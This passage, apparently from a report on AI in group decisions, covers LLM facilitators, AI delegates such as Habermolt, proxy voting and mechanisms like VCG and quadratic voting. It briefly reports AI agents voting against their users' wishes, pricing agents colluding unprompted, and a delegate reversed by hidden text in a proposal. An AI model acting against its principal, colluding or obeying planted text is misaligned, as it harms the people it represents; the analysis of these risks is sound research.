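More recent experiments put a language model into a live group chat, where it summarizes, asks questions and encourages quiet members to speak. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain et al., 2026) describes a November 2025 experiment in which 879 people, in groups of three, discussed how to divide money among charities, in discussions of up to five minutes each. Their choices determined where $7,200 in real donations went, and groups that agreed more had more influence over the result.

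The larger of their two studies, with 225 groups, compared two AI facilitators with no facilitator. Neither facilitator significantly increased agreement. There was little room for improvement, because the typical group already scored 91 out of 100 after its first-round discussion. Participants still preferred having a facilitator, often because they felt it included everyone. But messages were no more evenly spread among the three members, and people wrote slightly fewer of them. Message counts are a crude measure of inclusion, since someone who writes once and gets a thoughtful response may feel heard. Still, these results show that an organizer can't learn from a satisfaction survey whether quiet members spoke more.

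The facilitators also changed how groups divided the money. One worked from a list of common problems in discussions, such as agreeing too early, and its groups gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less than groups without a facilitator did. Groups with a facilitator that mainly summarized gave it 3.8 points less. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and with nine charities and two facilitators they had 18 chances to find a difference. Even so, chance alone would produce a result as strong as theirs less than 2% of the time. They suggest that the facilitators kept restating splits that participants had proposed, which made unusual proposals seem more important. A human note-taker could do the same by accident, but one model that facilitates thousands of groups could push them all in the same direction.

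In the smaller study, which compared three models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini wrote more than 80% of the words in the chat. Participants liked those two better than Claude 4.5 Haiku, which wrote less than half as much as either.

In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked groups of three strangers to choose the best of three job candidates. All three members knew the same four facts about each candidate, and each member also knew two that the others didn't. Each member's own facts pointed to a different candidate. The task had a right answer, but a group could identify it only by pooling what its members knew. After each message, GPT-5 judged whether it would help to summarize the discussion, prompt a quiet member or argue for an alternative. GPT-5 had no access to the facts about the candidates.

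Without a facilitator, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) agreed on the right candidate. With one, 26 of 46 did (56.5%), whether it wrote to the whole group or to each member privately. Because so few groups took part, the true effect could be much smaller or larger. Some of the gain may come from better coordination rather than better judgment, because a group counted as correct only if all three members chose the right candidate, and groups with a facilitator were more likely to vote unanimously. Of the six privately known facts about the best candidate, groups shared an average of 1.7 without a facilitator and 2.3 with one that addressed everyone, so most of these facts still never came up. Córdova and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which AI facilitation increased information sharing without reliably improving decisions.

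These results are consistent if facilitators are most useful when people hold facts that the others need. For example, a facilitator's question might prompt the resident who knows that the bypass would cross a well to say so. The charity groups already agreed and had no hidden facts to find.

None of these studies shows how AI compares with trained professionals. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) includes a condition with human mediators, but they were recruited on a website for paid study participants, and an AI system played one of the two parties in each dispute.

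### From five people to thousands

The researchers tested the Habermas Machine only on groups of up to five. Computing power isn't the main obstacle to larger groups. If all 20,000 adults in the town wrote 65 words each, the drafting model would have to process 1.3 million words, and an election among 16 drafts would take 320,000 predictions from a fairly small model. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) describes AI systems that could summarize thousands of contributions, translate between languages in real time and moderate tens of thousands of people at once.

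Checking the result is a bigger problem. Five people can compare a group statement with five short opinions in a couple of minutes, but with a thousand opinions, nobody can easily tell whether the model has invented one or ignored fifty. In the follow-up, Tessler and colleagues suggest using other AI systems to criticize the statement and showing participants their predicted rankings so they can correct mistakes.

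Their main proposal, described in the first section, seats 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables of ten and has the system merge the tables' statements in two further steps. Each step is small enough for a person to check, but a minority's concern can be lost along the way. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 residents live beside the route and the organizers assign seats at random, so each table has one of them on average. If a statement mentions a concern only when at least three of its ten sources raise it, about seven of the 100 tables' statements will mention theirs. Those seven are spread over ten clusters, so most or all of the clusters' statements will leave the concern out, and the final statement almost certainly will too.

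If the 100 neighbors sat together, they would fill ten tables and could form a cluster of their own. The final text might still omit their concern, but the council could read their cluster's statement. Whoever assigns the seats therefore influences the result, like someone who draws electoral districts. The proposal also doesn't specify who votes on the merged statements. If all the residents voted, each could reject a merger that misrepresented their table, but everyone would have to stay for every step.

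Nobody has yet shown that this works with a thousand real people, and simulations are a poor substitute. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, took 100 groups of people who had discussed a logic puzzle and replaced each person with an AI agent that started from that person's answer. In comparisons designed to treat people and agents alike, the agents reached full consensus 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the people did. The agents' consensus also didn't indicate whether a group had the right answer. A town that tested its tables on AI agents would probably greatly overestimate how easily people reach agreement.

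Large-scale mediation also depends on people taking part. Sharoff describes a survey of 1,850 Germans who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were already skeptical of AI. They were judging only a description of AI facilitation, and people who try it may like it, as the charity groups did. But if skeptics stay away, even a perfectly fair mediator will produce a statement that omits their views.

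### Whether consensus is the right target

Some critics object to making consensus the goal. Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, warns that a system for generating consensus raises problems about what kind of agreement it produces and whom it includes. As Zaghouani (2026) summarizes the argument in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Habermas did not think people should organize deliberation around reaching consensus; he thought some consensus had to exist before they could really exchange reasons. A machine that searches for the most acceptable wording may therefore skip the exchange of reasons that would make the agreement worth having.

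Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, adds that the design reduces people to writing opinions and rating texts, without even choosing the question. In the experiments, a language model generated 10,000 questions from 175 examples, and the researchers removed some, including those likely to provoke offensive comments. This criticism describes the experiments fairly, but a town using the system could easily bring its own question. Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, argue more broadly against treating democracy's problems as ones for technology to solve.

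The developers reply that common ground doesn't have to mean consensus. A group statement can say that the members agree on one point and disagree on another, which gives them an agenda for the next discussion. The developers also say that the system should produce proposals for people to approve or reject, never binding policies. This answers much of the objection in principle. In practice, the system selects the statement people are likely to rank highest, so it would include an honest account of their differences only if they preferred statements that had one.

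Zaghouani proposes a system in which every draft would have to include a line naming a conflict that remains unresolved, and participants could challenge any clause that misrepresented them. To find out whose words had shaped a clause, the system would remove one person's contribution, generate the statement again and check whether the clause had changed. These ideas are sensible, but the system is still a plan and has not been tested.

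In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, the technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra objects that people who never talk to each other aren't deliberating. The experiments measured agreement but not whether participants came to trust or respect the other side. If the people beside the route never meet the commuters, the two groups may accept the same text and remain just as suspicious of each other. The case for private mediation is that nobody can dominate the discussion or shame others into silence. Tessler and colleagues report that participants often said they had learned about other views and almost never felt unwanted pressure.

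Whether a group should meet or just have an AI mediator draft a statement depends on the purpose. Neighbors who must live with a road for decades probably need to meet, while two companies that want a contract may only need the wording. A town could also have residents talk in small groups first, then use the system to draft a statement.

### Agreement on a text and agreement on action

Sætra also asks whether the system only finds wording that people can agree on and leaves the conflict unresolved. Almost everyone in the town could accept the statement "We should reduce traffic while protecting the people who live beside the route". But supporters of the bypass would take it as approval to build the road, and opponents would take it as a reason not to.

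The experimental data suggest that this happens. In the first cohort, every group chose a statement, but more than 60% of groups still weren't all on the same side at the end. Participants said in about 67% of cases that the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original opinion did, and in about 60% of cases that their view had not changed. They must have given both answers in at least 27% of cases. The statement may have expressed these people's views better than they had themselves, or it may have been broad enough to fit different views.

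A broad statement can still rule out plans that nobody would accept. Before a council relies on one, it should ask the same residents a few concrete questions, such as whether they would build the bypass if noise barriers added $2 million to the cost. If people who endorsed the statement give opposite answers, the council still needs a vote.

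## AI delegates that vote and deliberate for absent people

An AI mediator still needs people to write opinions, rank drafts and come back for another round. Few of the town's 20,000 adults would do that for one road, and even fewer would do it for the next forty decisions. An AI delegate takes part in a resident's place. The food-donation models voted for absent people too, but a delegate can also propose and argue, and it works for one person, who can inspect and correct it.

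### From augmented democracy to Habermolt

César Hidalgo, who also worked on the Brazilian experiment on predicted votes, proposed augmented democracy in 2018. Each citizen would have a software agent that learned their views and voted on their behalf on every bill, so a country could have direct democracy without everyone reading every bill. *One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) develops a similar plan in which each citizen decides how much freedom their agent has and can take over on any question.

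Lavi accepts that such agents threaten the secret ballot, but replies that armies and banks also keep sensitive data on computers, and that many people now share their politics online. This overlooks one purpose of the secret ballot, which is to stop voters from proving to a vote buyer or an employer how they voted. A resident could provide that proof by showing the delegate's file.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* describes Habermolt, which Joseph Low and Oscar Duys built in 2026, as the first public platform on which AI agents deliberate for people. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *HABERMOLT*, explain how it works:

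1. The agent interviews its user and writes what it learns into a memory, a text file that it uses in every deliberation.
2. On a schedule that the user sets, the agent looks through the open deliberations and joins those for which it judges its memory sufficient. Users can also send it to a particular deliberation, in which case it first interviews them on the topic.
3. The agent writes a short opinion for its user. It may also propose a consensus statement, and it ranks the statements that all the agents have proposed. The Schulze method picks the winner.
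4. A weekly email shows the user one of the agent's recent actions, the one that another model rates as most likely to misrepresent them. The user can edit the opinion, have the agent rewrite it or withdraw it.

By May 2026 the platform had 140 deliberations, 159 agents and 2,404 opinions.

### What counts as a faithful delegate

In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) argue that a delegate need not say exactly what its principal, the person it represents, would have said, because a different wording may have no effect on the decision. But a close match can still be inadequate, since small differences may add up over several rounds.

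Jarrett and colleagues judge a delegate by whether the group reaches an equally good outcome with the delegate as it would with the person. For a given mechanism and a payoff function, which gives the value of each outcome to each participant, the delegate's error is the difference in expected payoff between the two cases. They take the largest such error over a chosen class of mechanisms and payoff functions. A perfect delegate has zero error for every combination in the class.

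Jarrett and colleagues tested this on data from the Habermas Machine experiments. They trained models on the critiques of 1,828 participants, had the models write critiques for 462 others, and gave the AI mediator these critiques instead of the real ones. The revised group statements had about the same predicted approval as before, while critiques from untrained models made them clearly worse. The test was limited because people still wrote the original opinions and a model estimated the approval. Jarrett and colleagues say they want such delegates for simulations and don't recommend them as substitutes for people in real decisions.

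Replacing only one person's critique changed the result little, even with the weakest model, apparently because the mediator tends to ignore unusual critiques. This suggests that the criterion can be too easy to meet. In a vote among 20,000 residents, a delegate that voted at random would almost always pass, since a single vote hardly ever changes the result. Even if delegates replaced everyone, their mistakes could cancel out, and the town would get the right road although thousands of delegates had voted wrongly. The criterion is demanding only if the class of mechanisms includes some in which one person's answer matters a lot, such as letting that person decide alone. A town should therefore also check how often each delegate votes as its principal would.

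A delegate also needs something to work with. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, model its expected position as

λθ + (1 − λ)μ

where θ is the person's true preference, μ is the AI model's default, and λ rises from 0 to 1 as the person reveals more. If a resident wants to spend $9 million on noise barriers, the default is $5 million and λ is 0.25, the delegate will on average ask for $6 million.

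Chen and colleagues analyze two people whose delegates' positions are averaged to reach a decision. Someone whose view is close to their delegate's default position has no reason to reveal anything, because the delegate already represents them well. People reveal more when they are on opposite sides of the default than when they are on the same side. This is because opponents have to counter each other's influence on the decision, whereas people on the same side can rely on what the other reveals.

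In a group of 20,000, one person's position barely moves the average, which suggests that most residents would tell their delegates very little. A delegate saves them the trouble of reading a traffic study but doesn't give them more reason to care about the result. Instructing a delegate also takes more effort for people with unusual views, who have the most to explain.

### Similar opinions from different people

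Many agents on Habermolt appear to have fallen back on a default. Low and colleagues measured how alike opinions in the same deliberation were by turning each text into a list of numbers and calculating the lists' cosine similarity, which compares their directions and equals 1 when the directions are the same. The 766 opinions that agents wrote on their own had a mean similarity of 0.745, compared with 0.649 for the 33 opinions that followed an interview on the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 autonomous opinions began with "Technical safety governance is".

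Agents that users ran on their own systems, presumably with a wider range of models, scored 0.747, so the sameness probably isn't specific to one model. Opinions based on longer memories were, if anything, slightly more alike. But the researchers counted any memory of at least 200 characters, about two sentences, as substantial, so some agents may have joined deliberations with no relevant memories.

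Low and colleagues argue that the mix of users can't explain the whole gap between 0.745 and 0.649, but it might explain more than they allow. There were only 33 interview opinions, and people who sit through an interview on a topic probably care about it and may have more distinctive views. Still, the repeated opening is hard to explain without a shared default. Delegates with a shared default also share errors, and adding more delegates doesn't cancel those errors out.

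### Filling in rankings for absent users

New statements keep arriving on Habermolt after agents have ranked the old ones. The platform inserts each new statement in the middle of every existing ranking and counts the rankings again. Low and colleagues call this an unbiased starting position, which agents can adjust later.

Placing a new statement in the middle of every agent's ranking can still decide the result. Suppose 100 agents have ranked four statements, and 60 of them have statement W in their top two. A new statement enters every ranking between second and third place, so it loses to W by 60 to 40, even if all 100 users would prefer it. Now suppose there are three statements, each ranked first by a third of the agents. A new statement placed second, the middle rank, in every ranking beats each of the others by two to one and wins, although almost no agent has evaluated it.

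Neither case would matter much if agents soon updated their rankings, but the platform's data contained exactly one ranking per agent per deliberation, which suggests that they rarely did. The Schulze method works from pairwise totals and doesn't require complete rankings, although Low and colleagues say it does. The platform could therefore leave an agent out of any comparison that the agent hasn't made.

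### Representative or actionable statements

Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a consensus statement, using ten of the platform's deliberations. For each agent, two AI models judged whether a statement represented the agent's user better than a plain summary written by one model in one step. They also rated, from 1 to 5, how close each statement came to a policy someone could carry out.

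| Method | Preferred to plain summary (GPT judge / Claude judge) | Actionability (GPT judge / Claude judge) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain summary | 50% / 50% | 1.8 / 1.4 |
| Summary by a model told to be specific | 26% / 87% | 3.9 / 2.9 |
| Habermolt's own method | 62% / 93% | 2.2 / 1.5 |

Low and colleagues conclude that designers have to choose between making a statement representative and making it actionable. A statement that names a budget or a deadline loses the support of agents whose users dislike that detail, while one that everyone recognizes as their own tends to be vague. The GPT judge's scores support this conclusion, but the Claude judge's hardly do, since they rated the specific summary almost as representative as Habermolt's statement and nearly twice as actionable. No users took part in the judging, so the trade-off is plausible but not yet established.

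Habermolt's agents both write the statements and rank them, and methods that separated the two jobs did worse in the comparison. The researchers had expected combining the jobs to be the problem, because agents might write to win rather than to represent their users.

### Users who don't come back

The design relies on users to catch their agents' mistakes. Of the 91 users whose Habermolt agents had submitted an opinion, only 8 had ever revised one. The agents' opinions were similar to one another, which makes it doubtful that users left them unchanged because the agents were usually right. The Cooperative AI Foundation suggests instead that people don't check what was said for them when nothing depends on the result.

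Correcting an agent's memory also changes only its future opinions, not those it has already submitted. The average agent had submitted about 15, and a user whose agent had misread their view on road tolls would have to find and correct each affected one. The more a delegate does for someone, the more that person has to check. An edit also doesn't show whether the user is correcting a mistake or has changed their mind, although the platform could ask.

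### Simulated legislatures

AI delegates that bargain with each other need more information than how the people they represent would vote. *Training AI to Govern for Us* describes a Stanford class in which agents had matched their students on 62% of votes. The instructors then put the agents into a simulated legislature to vote on three divisive shareholder proposals. Each agent had 100 tokens and could make public statements and buy or sell votes. Students could watch but not intervene, and software enforced every deal.

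One agent sold its vote on every proposal. Another sold its vote on the proposal its student cared least about and spent the tokens on the other two. The student said he would have wanted this. A third voted against its student's wishes every time and gave no clear reason.

Many agents also paid others that were already voting their way. This can make sense if a deal locks in a supporter before an opponent can buy the vote, but students watching saw no sign of such a plan. The agents' memories recorded what students thought about the issues but little about how much they cared or what they would refuse to trade. The tokens were worth nothing outside the game, so the experiment is weak evidence of how agents would behave with real money or power at stake.

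In an earlier experiment, Hall gave a group of AI agents invented goals and a pool of tokens too small to meet all the goals, and encouraged them to write their own constitution. Over twelve sessions, the constitution grew from under 200 words to almost 10,000, longer than the US Constitution with its amendments. The agents spent nearly all their debate on procedure, and wrote that they might have created loopholes they could no longer track.

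This was a single run, but there is good reason to expect the same elsewhere. Human committees stop arguing about procedure partly because their members want to leave, and AI agents have no such reason to stop. A town that used an assembly of AI delegates could cap the length of the assembly's rules and let only residents change them.

### AI in shareholder voting

Companies are a likely place for AI delegates to spread because few small shareholders vote. Hunter (2026), in *SEC Puts Proxy Voting in Self-Driving Mode*, reports turnout of about 30% among individual investors and 77% among institutions. Some fund managers now let investors choose among a few ready-made voting policies, but only 2% of eligible investors joined Vanguard's pilot program, according to Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025), in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*.

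Fulay and colleagues propose giving each fund investor an AI representative. A model would estimate the probability that the investor supports a proposal, and the fund would add up these probabilities, weighted by the size of each investment. The fund could then split its votes in proportion to the totals or cast them all with the majority. The investor would receive an explanation of each vote and could correct the model.

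A standing voting instruction is a simpler delegate that needs no AI. In September 2025, staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) cleared a program in which Exxon Mobil's individual shareholders could give a standing instruction to vote their shares as the board recommends. A year later, the staff cleared Tesla's version for any company that runs it the same way.

Such a default can change results. Suppose individuals own 30% of a company's shares and everyone votes at the average rates. Individuals then vote 9% of all shares and institutions about 54%. Suppose also that a proposal the board opposes wins 55% of these votes and passes. If half of the absent individuals' shares automatically followed the board, it would get 47% and fail. The investor James McRitchie called the design "blatantly one-sided" and argued that shareholders should be able to give standing instructions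 based on their own priorities, such as climate protection. The SEC staff replied that companies don't have to offer this, but said that a program could, with some conditions, let shareholders follow a third party's recommendations. That might leave room for an AI adviser.

JPMorgan's Proxy IQ, the best-known AI system in shareholder voting, works for the bank's asset-management arm rather than as a delegate for individual investors. The arm manages more than $7 trillion, and Reuters' *JPMorgan’s asset management arm to end use of proxy advisers in US* (2026) reported from an internal memo that it would stop using outside voting advisers in the United States. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Cooley's *First Institutional Investor to Stop Using Proxy Advisors?*, reported that the bank instead uses Proxy IQ to manage its votes, and that the AI analyzes data from more than 3,000 annual meetings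 and gives recommendations to portfolio managers.

The Journal's report supports the claim that the AI advises and people vote, but other accounts give the AI a larger role. Torrenzano (2026), in *Jamie Dimon's bombshell on proxy advisory delivers a body blow*, says JPMorgan will rely solely on an AI-driven voting platform and may become a gatekeeper itself. Hall describes an AI system that votes $7 trillion in client assets.

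Advice can still become a decision if nobody ever departs from it. Brian Daly, who directs the SEC's investment management division, made this point about human advisers in a speech published on the CLS Blue Sky Blog as *SEC Investment Management Head Addresses Proxy Voting* (2026). He said that overriding a default takes a lot of effort, and asked whether clients benefit when a manager's votes nearly match an adviser's standard policy. He also recommended AI agents as a nearly free alternative, provided that people review their output. His question applies to AI agents too, and JPMorgan could answer it by publishing how often its managers vote against Proxy IQ's recommendations.

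An AI delegate that replaces a proxy adviser may still make the same recommendations. In *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It*, Hall wrote instructions that made a model agree with the proxy adviser ISS on more than 90% of 35 real proposals. Hall's personal delegate gave the recommendation Hall wanted on a difficult Microsoft proposal, until hidden text in the proposal reversed it (the section "How AI changes the manipulation of collective decisions" covers such attacks).

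### Instructions or judgment

In 1774 Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol, who had just elected him to Parliament, that a representative owed them his judgment and would betray them if he sacrificed it to their opinion. The opposing view is that representatives should follow their voters' instructions. Political theorists call the first kind of representative a trustee and the second a delegate. An AI delegate, despite its name, can act as either.

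The argument for letting AI delegates use judgment is that nobody can tell them in advance how to vote on every amendment, and people might change their minds if they knew more. A resident might think differently about a proposed bypass, for example, if they had time to read the traffic study. Fulay and colleagues hope that AI representatives will eventually predict how people would vote if they had the time and knowledge to study each proposal.

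But Burke was one of 558 members of Parliament, each with his own judgment, and Bristol's voters could remove him. In 1780 he withdrew from the election there because he had lost so much support. If 20,000 delegates all rely on the judgment of the same AI model, the town in effect has a single trustee. Habermolt's users also rarely corrected their agents, let alone dismissed them. Together, these are a strong reason for AI delegates to follow instructions wherever they have them.

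Delegation is harder when the principal has no view. Suppose the council asks whether the bypass should have a toll, and a resident has never thought about it. By Jarrett and colleagues' criterion, her delegate should do what she would have done, which is probably to leave the question blank. A blank answer would be faithful to her, but it would give her no more influence than she had without a delegate.

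The delegate could instead guess her position from her other opinions. In the Stanford class, one agent told its student that he wanted companies to be transparent rather than restricted, a principle he had never stated but recognized as his own. Such guesses can be good, but the person needs to confirm them. Otherwise, the delegate may be voting for the model's default rather than the person's view. If 12,000 of the 20,000 residents have no view on the toll and their delegates all adopt the same default, that default wins even if the other 8,000 residents all oppose it.

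Asking the resident is better, although the question can shape the answer. The Cooperative AI Foundation gives the example of a ban on social media for children under 15. A parent will lean toward the ban if the agent asks about children's mental health, and against it if the agent asks whether the state should decide what teenagers do online. An agent could ask both questions and record whether the answers agree.

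If the resident doesn't reply, the safest default is for the delegate to abstain. The town should publish the number of abstentions, so that nobody mistakes 8,000 votes for the opinion of 20,000 people. Residents who don't want to abstain could name a fallback in advance, such as a neighbor they trust or a citizens' panel.

A town could also test whether to give delegates more freedom. It would draw 200 residents by lot, ask for their first opinions on the toll, and have each resident's delegate predict how that resident would vote after studying it. The town would then pay the residents to spend a day reading the traffic study and hearing speakers from both sides before they voted. If the predictions matched the final votes better than the residents' first opinions did, the town would have some reason to let delegates use judgment on questions of that kind.

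## Payments that reward honest reports

A delegate that knows exactly how much a resident cares about the bypass may still serve them better by exaggerating, if exaggeration carries no penalty. Economists have designed payments that remove this incentive. They call a mechanism strategy-proof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences, whatever others report.

### Charging people for their effect on others

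Suppose three neighbors are deciding whether to build a footbridge. After paying a share of the building cost, Ruth would gain $30 and Sam $20, but Tom would lose $40 because the bridge would overlook his garden. Each reports a gain or loss, and they build the bridge if the total is positive. If all three report honestly, the total is $10, so they build.

Under the Clarke pivot rule, people pay only if their report changed the decision, and they pay what the change costs the others.

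| | Report | Total of the other two | Decision without this person | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | +$30 | −$20 | Don't build | $20 |
| Sam | +$20 | −$10 | Don't build | $10 |
| Tom | −$40 | +$50 | Build | $0 |

Ruth's report affects whether she gets the bridge, but the price of $20 depends only on what Sam and Tom report. Any report above $20 gets her the bridge at the same price, so exaggerating gains her nothing. If she reported only $15, the group wouldn't build, and she would miss a net gain of $10. Tom could stop the bridge by reporting a loss of more than $50, but he would have to pay $50 to avoid a loss of $40. The same reasoning works for any amounts, so nobody has to guess what the others will say.

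The economist William Vickrey had used this idea for auctions in 1961. In a Vickrey auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, which is what the item was worth to the person who would otherwise have won it. Ausubel and Milgrom say in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction* that economists largely ignored this discovery for a decade. Clarke (1971) applied the same principle to public goods, and Theodore Groves generalized it in 1973, so economists call the family Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanisms. With more than two alternatives, the group picks the one with the highest total value, and each person pays the amount of value that everyone else loses because that person took part. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply because people report dollar amounts, not just rankings.

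### Why the money can't simply go back

The bridge creates $10 of value, but Ruth and Sam pay $30 between them. If that money leaves the group, the three neighbors are together $20 worse off than without the bridge.

Splitting the $30 equally would give Tom $10, but he could get more by lying. If he reported a loss of $49, the group would still build, but Ruth would pay $29 and Sam $19, and Tom's third would rise to $16. Giving him all the money as compensation would make lying even more profitable.

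Tideman and Tullock (1976), in *A New and Superior Process for Making Social Choices*, therefore recommended wasting the money or giving it to people who hadn't voted. Two communities could also swap their collections. They argued that the sums would be tiny in large groups, and estimated that a vote by all US citizens on the annual federal budget would collect about $2,000 in total.

In the first section's example, if everyone reported honestly, 6,000 households would report a total of $600,000 for the bypass and 400 would report a total of $2 million against it. The town would drop the plan, and nobody would pay anything because no single household could change that result.

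But if the bypass were worth $400 to each supporter instead of $100, the town would build it, and the 400 households would each lose $5,000 without compensation. Tideman and Tullock accepted that their process could confiscate property this way, as majority rule can, and suggested constitutional limits. The town could require compensation, for example, but someone other than the owners would have to set the amount.

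### The Green–Laffont theorem

In 1979 the economists Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved that when people may value the options in any way, no mechanism can have all three of these properties:

- Efficiency: it always picks the option with the highest total value.
- Strategy-proofness: nobody can gain by misreporting.
- Budget balance: the payments among participants always add up to zero.

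Nath and Sandholm (2016) proved in *Efficiency and Budget Balance in General Quasi-linear Domains* that if a strategy-proof mechanism balances its budget, uses no lottery and treats all options alike, it must ignore at least one person's values when it chooses. This person, whom they call a sink, receives the other people's payments.

If Ruth is the sink, the group considers only Sam's +$20 and Tom's −$40. It doesn't build, and Tom pays Ruth $20 because his report changed the decision. If Sam is the sink, the group again doesn't build, and Tom pays Sam $30. The group makes the efficient choice, which is to build, only if Tom is the sink, so picking the sink at random would give the wrong result two times out of three.

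A large town would lose much less, because one household rarely changes the total. Nath and Sandholm proved that the worst-case loss per person shrinks in proportion to 1/*n* for *n* people. The town could draw one household by lot, ignore its report and give it whatever the others paid.

A group that wants to use everyone's report can sometimes return part of the money it collects. *Undominated Groves Mechanisms* (2012) describes rebates that preserve the incentive to be honest because each person's rebate doesn't depend on their own report. A group can also make efficient decisions and balance its budget exactly if everyone knows how likely each possible value is, but honesty is then the best policy only on average, and only if others are honest. An AI system that predicts preferences could supply the probabilities, although its operator's estimates would then affect what people pay.

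### Two people can defeat the rule

Suppose Ruth and Sam agree to report +$100 each. Without Ruth's report, the total would still be +$60, so she hasn't changed the decision and pays nothing. The same is true of Sam. They would still get the bridge for free if it cost Tom $60, even though the true total would then be −$10 and the group shouldn't build it.

The trick also works in a town. Two supporters of the bypass who each reported $10 million could get it built without paying anything, even though it would cause a net loss of $1.4 million. They would need to trust each other, because if one backed out, the other would owe about $1.4 million. Two opponents could respond with even larger numbers, and the reports would soon be meaningless. Tideman and Tullock admitted that coalitions could distort the result, but suspected that their process was less vulnerable to this than most voting methods.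 That seems wrong for a yes-or-no question, since controlling a majority vote takes half the votes, while two people can control this process.

AI delegates might make such agreements easier to reach. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) reports that language models that set prices for competing sellers arrive at prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. Setting prices repeatedly is different from reporting values once, but a town that lets delegates report for residents should test for the same behavior. One person with two accounts wouldn't need an accomplice (the section "How AI changes the manipulation of collective decisions" covers fake participants).

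### Quadratic voting

Posner and Weyl (2015) argue in *Voting Squared* that the one-person-one-vote rule gives too little weight to people with more at stake. Under quadratic voting, people buy votes for or against a proposal, and *v* votes cost *v*² dollars, so one vote costs $1 and ten cost $100.

Someone who has bought *v* votes can buy small fractions of another at a rate of about 2*v* dollars per vote. If winning is worth *u* dollars to them and each additional vote raises their chance of winning by *p*, that vote is worth *pu* dollars to them, so they stop buying at *v* = *pu*/2. If *p* is the same for everyone, people buy votes in proportion to how much they value winning, and the side with the larger total value wins.

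Suppose residents buy one vote for every $1,000 they have at stake. The 6,000 households that would each gain $100 from the bypass pay one cent each for a tenth of a vote, which gives them 600 votes in total. The 400 households that would each lose $5,000 pay $25 each for five votes, and win with 2,000 votes.

Other pricing rules don't have this effect. If every vote cost the same, people would buy either none or as many as they could afford. If *v* votes cost *v*³ dollars, someone who cared four times as much would buy only twice as many.

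Lalley and Weyl (2014), in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, proved that the expected loss from wrong decisions approaches zero as the number of voters grows. Their proof assumes a choice between two alternatives, values that are independent of each other and lie within a fixed range, and voters who know how those values are distributed and respond optimally to each other. They also found that *p* is not quite the same for everyone. When most of the value is on one side, a voter with an extreme opposing view may buy enough votes to overturn the outcome alone. Such a voter becomes less likely as the electorate grows, so the expected loss still approaches zero.

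Real voters are unlikely to estimate *p* so carefully. Supporters who believed their votes had twice their real influence would buy twice as many, so a campaign could gain votes by convincing its own side that the race was close.

Collusion is a problem for quadratic voting too, since ten votes cost one person $100 but cost ten people only $10 in total. Weyl, who helped develop the method, estimated in *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting* (2015) that collusion and unusual voter behavior usually reduce efficiency, but only slightly in plausible cases. The economist Robin Hanson was more worried, and wrote in *Collusion In Quadratic Voting* that collusion was his main concern about the method. Quadratic voting does resist collusion between two people better than the Clarke rule, because they still have to pay for their votes.

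Vote selling is a more serious threat. The post *quadratic voting and collusion* quotes Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, warning that if people can sell their votes, quadratic mechanisms turn back into one dollar, one vote. He wanted votes so private that even the voter couldn't prove how they had voted.

### Quadratic funding

In 2018 Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl proposed a related rule for dividing public money among projects. If person *i* donates *c*ᵢ to a project, the project receives

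(√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + … + √*c*ₙ)²

and a matching fund pays the difference between this amount and the donations. If 100 residents give $1 each to a playground, it receives $10,000, of which $9,900 is matching money. If one resident gives $100 to a statue, it receives $100 and no match.

To see why this funding rule is efficient, let *S* be the sum of the square roots of the contributions. One more dollar from person *i* adds *S*/√*c*ᵢ dollars to the project, so that person keeps giving until they value an extra dollar of funding at √*c*ᵢ/*S*. The donors' values add up to one dollar, so together they value the last dollar spent at exactly what it cost. This requires an unlimited matching fund and donors who ignore the taxes that pay for it. Real funds are limited, so organizers scale the matches down, and the result is no longer exactly efficient.

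Gitcoin, a platform for funding open-source software, has used quadratic funding since 2019 to distribute tens of millions of dollars. This is good evidence that the method is practical at scale, but weaker evidence that it is efficient, because nobody knows what the projects were worth to the donors.

### Money and equal credits

All these methods measure how much people care in dollars, which gives rich households an advantage. If a bypass would save two residents ten minutes a day, the richer one might report $3,000 and the poorer one $300 because that is all they can spare. The distortion largely cancels out if rich and poor people are spread evenly across both sides. If the rich want the bypass and the poor live beside it, the distortion could determine the result.

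One reply is to give everyone the same number of voting credits to spend across many decisions. In 2019, Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives used quadratic voting to rank spending bills. Each member had 100 credits, and a bill on equal pay came first. The members could evidently use the system, but the exercise didn't test whether it produced a better ranking than an ordinary vote would have.

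When residents vote with equal budgets of credits instead of money, their votes show which questions matter most to each person, but not how strongly one person feels compared with another. A resident who cares only about the bypass can buy ten votes on it with 100 credits, while one who cares equally about four questions can buy five votes on each, even though the second may care more about the bypass. Lalley and Weyl's proof for payments in money doesn't cover credits.

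They also give more power to whoever sets the agenda, as Hanson noted. An official who wanted the bypass could add a proposal to close the playground beside the route, so that the neighbors spent their credits defending the playground instead of opposing the bypass.

### Computers as designers of rules

People worked out all the rules above by hand. In 2002 the computer scientists Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm proposed automated mechanism design, in which a computer searches for the best rule for a given situation. The program chooses a decision and a set of payments for every possible combination of reports, so that nobody gains by lying.

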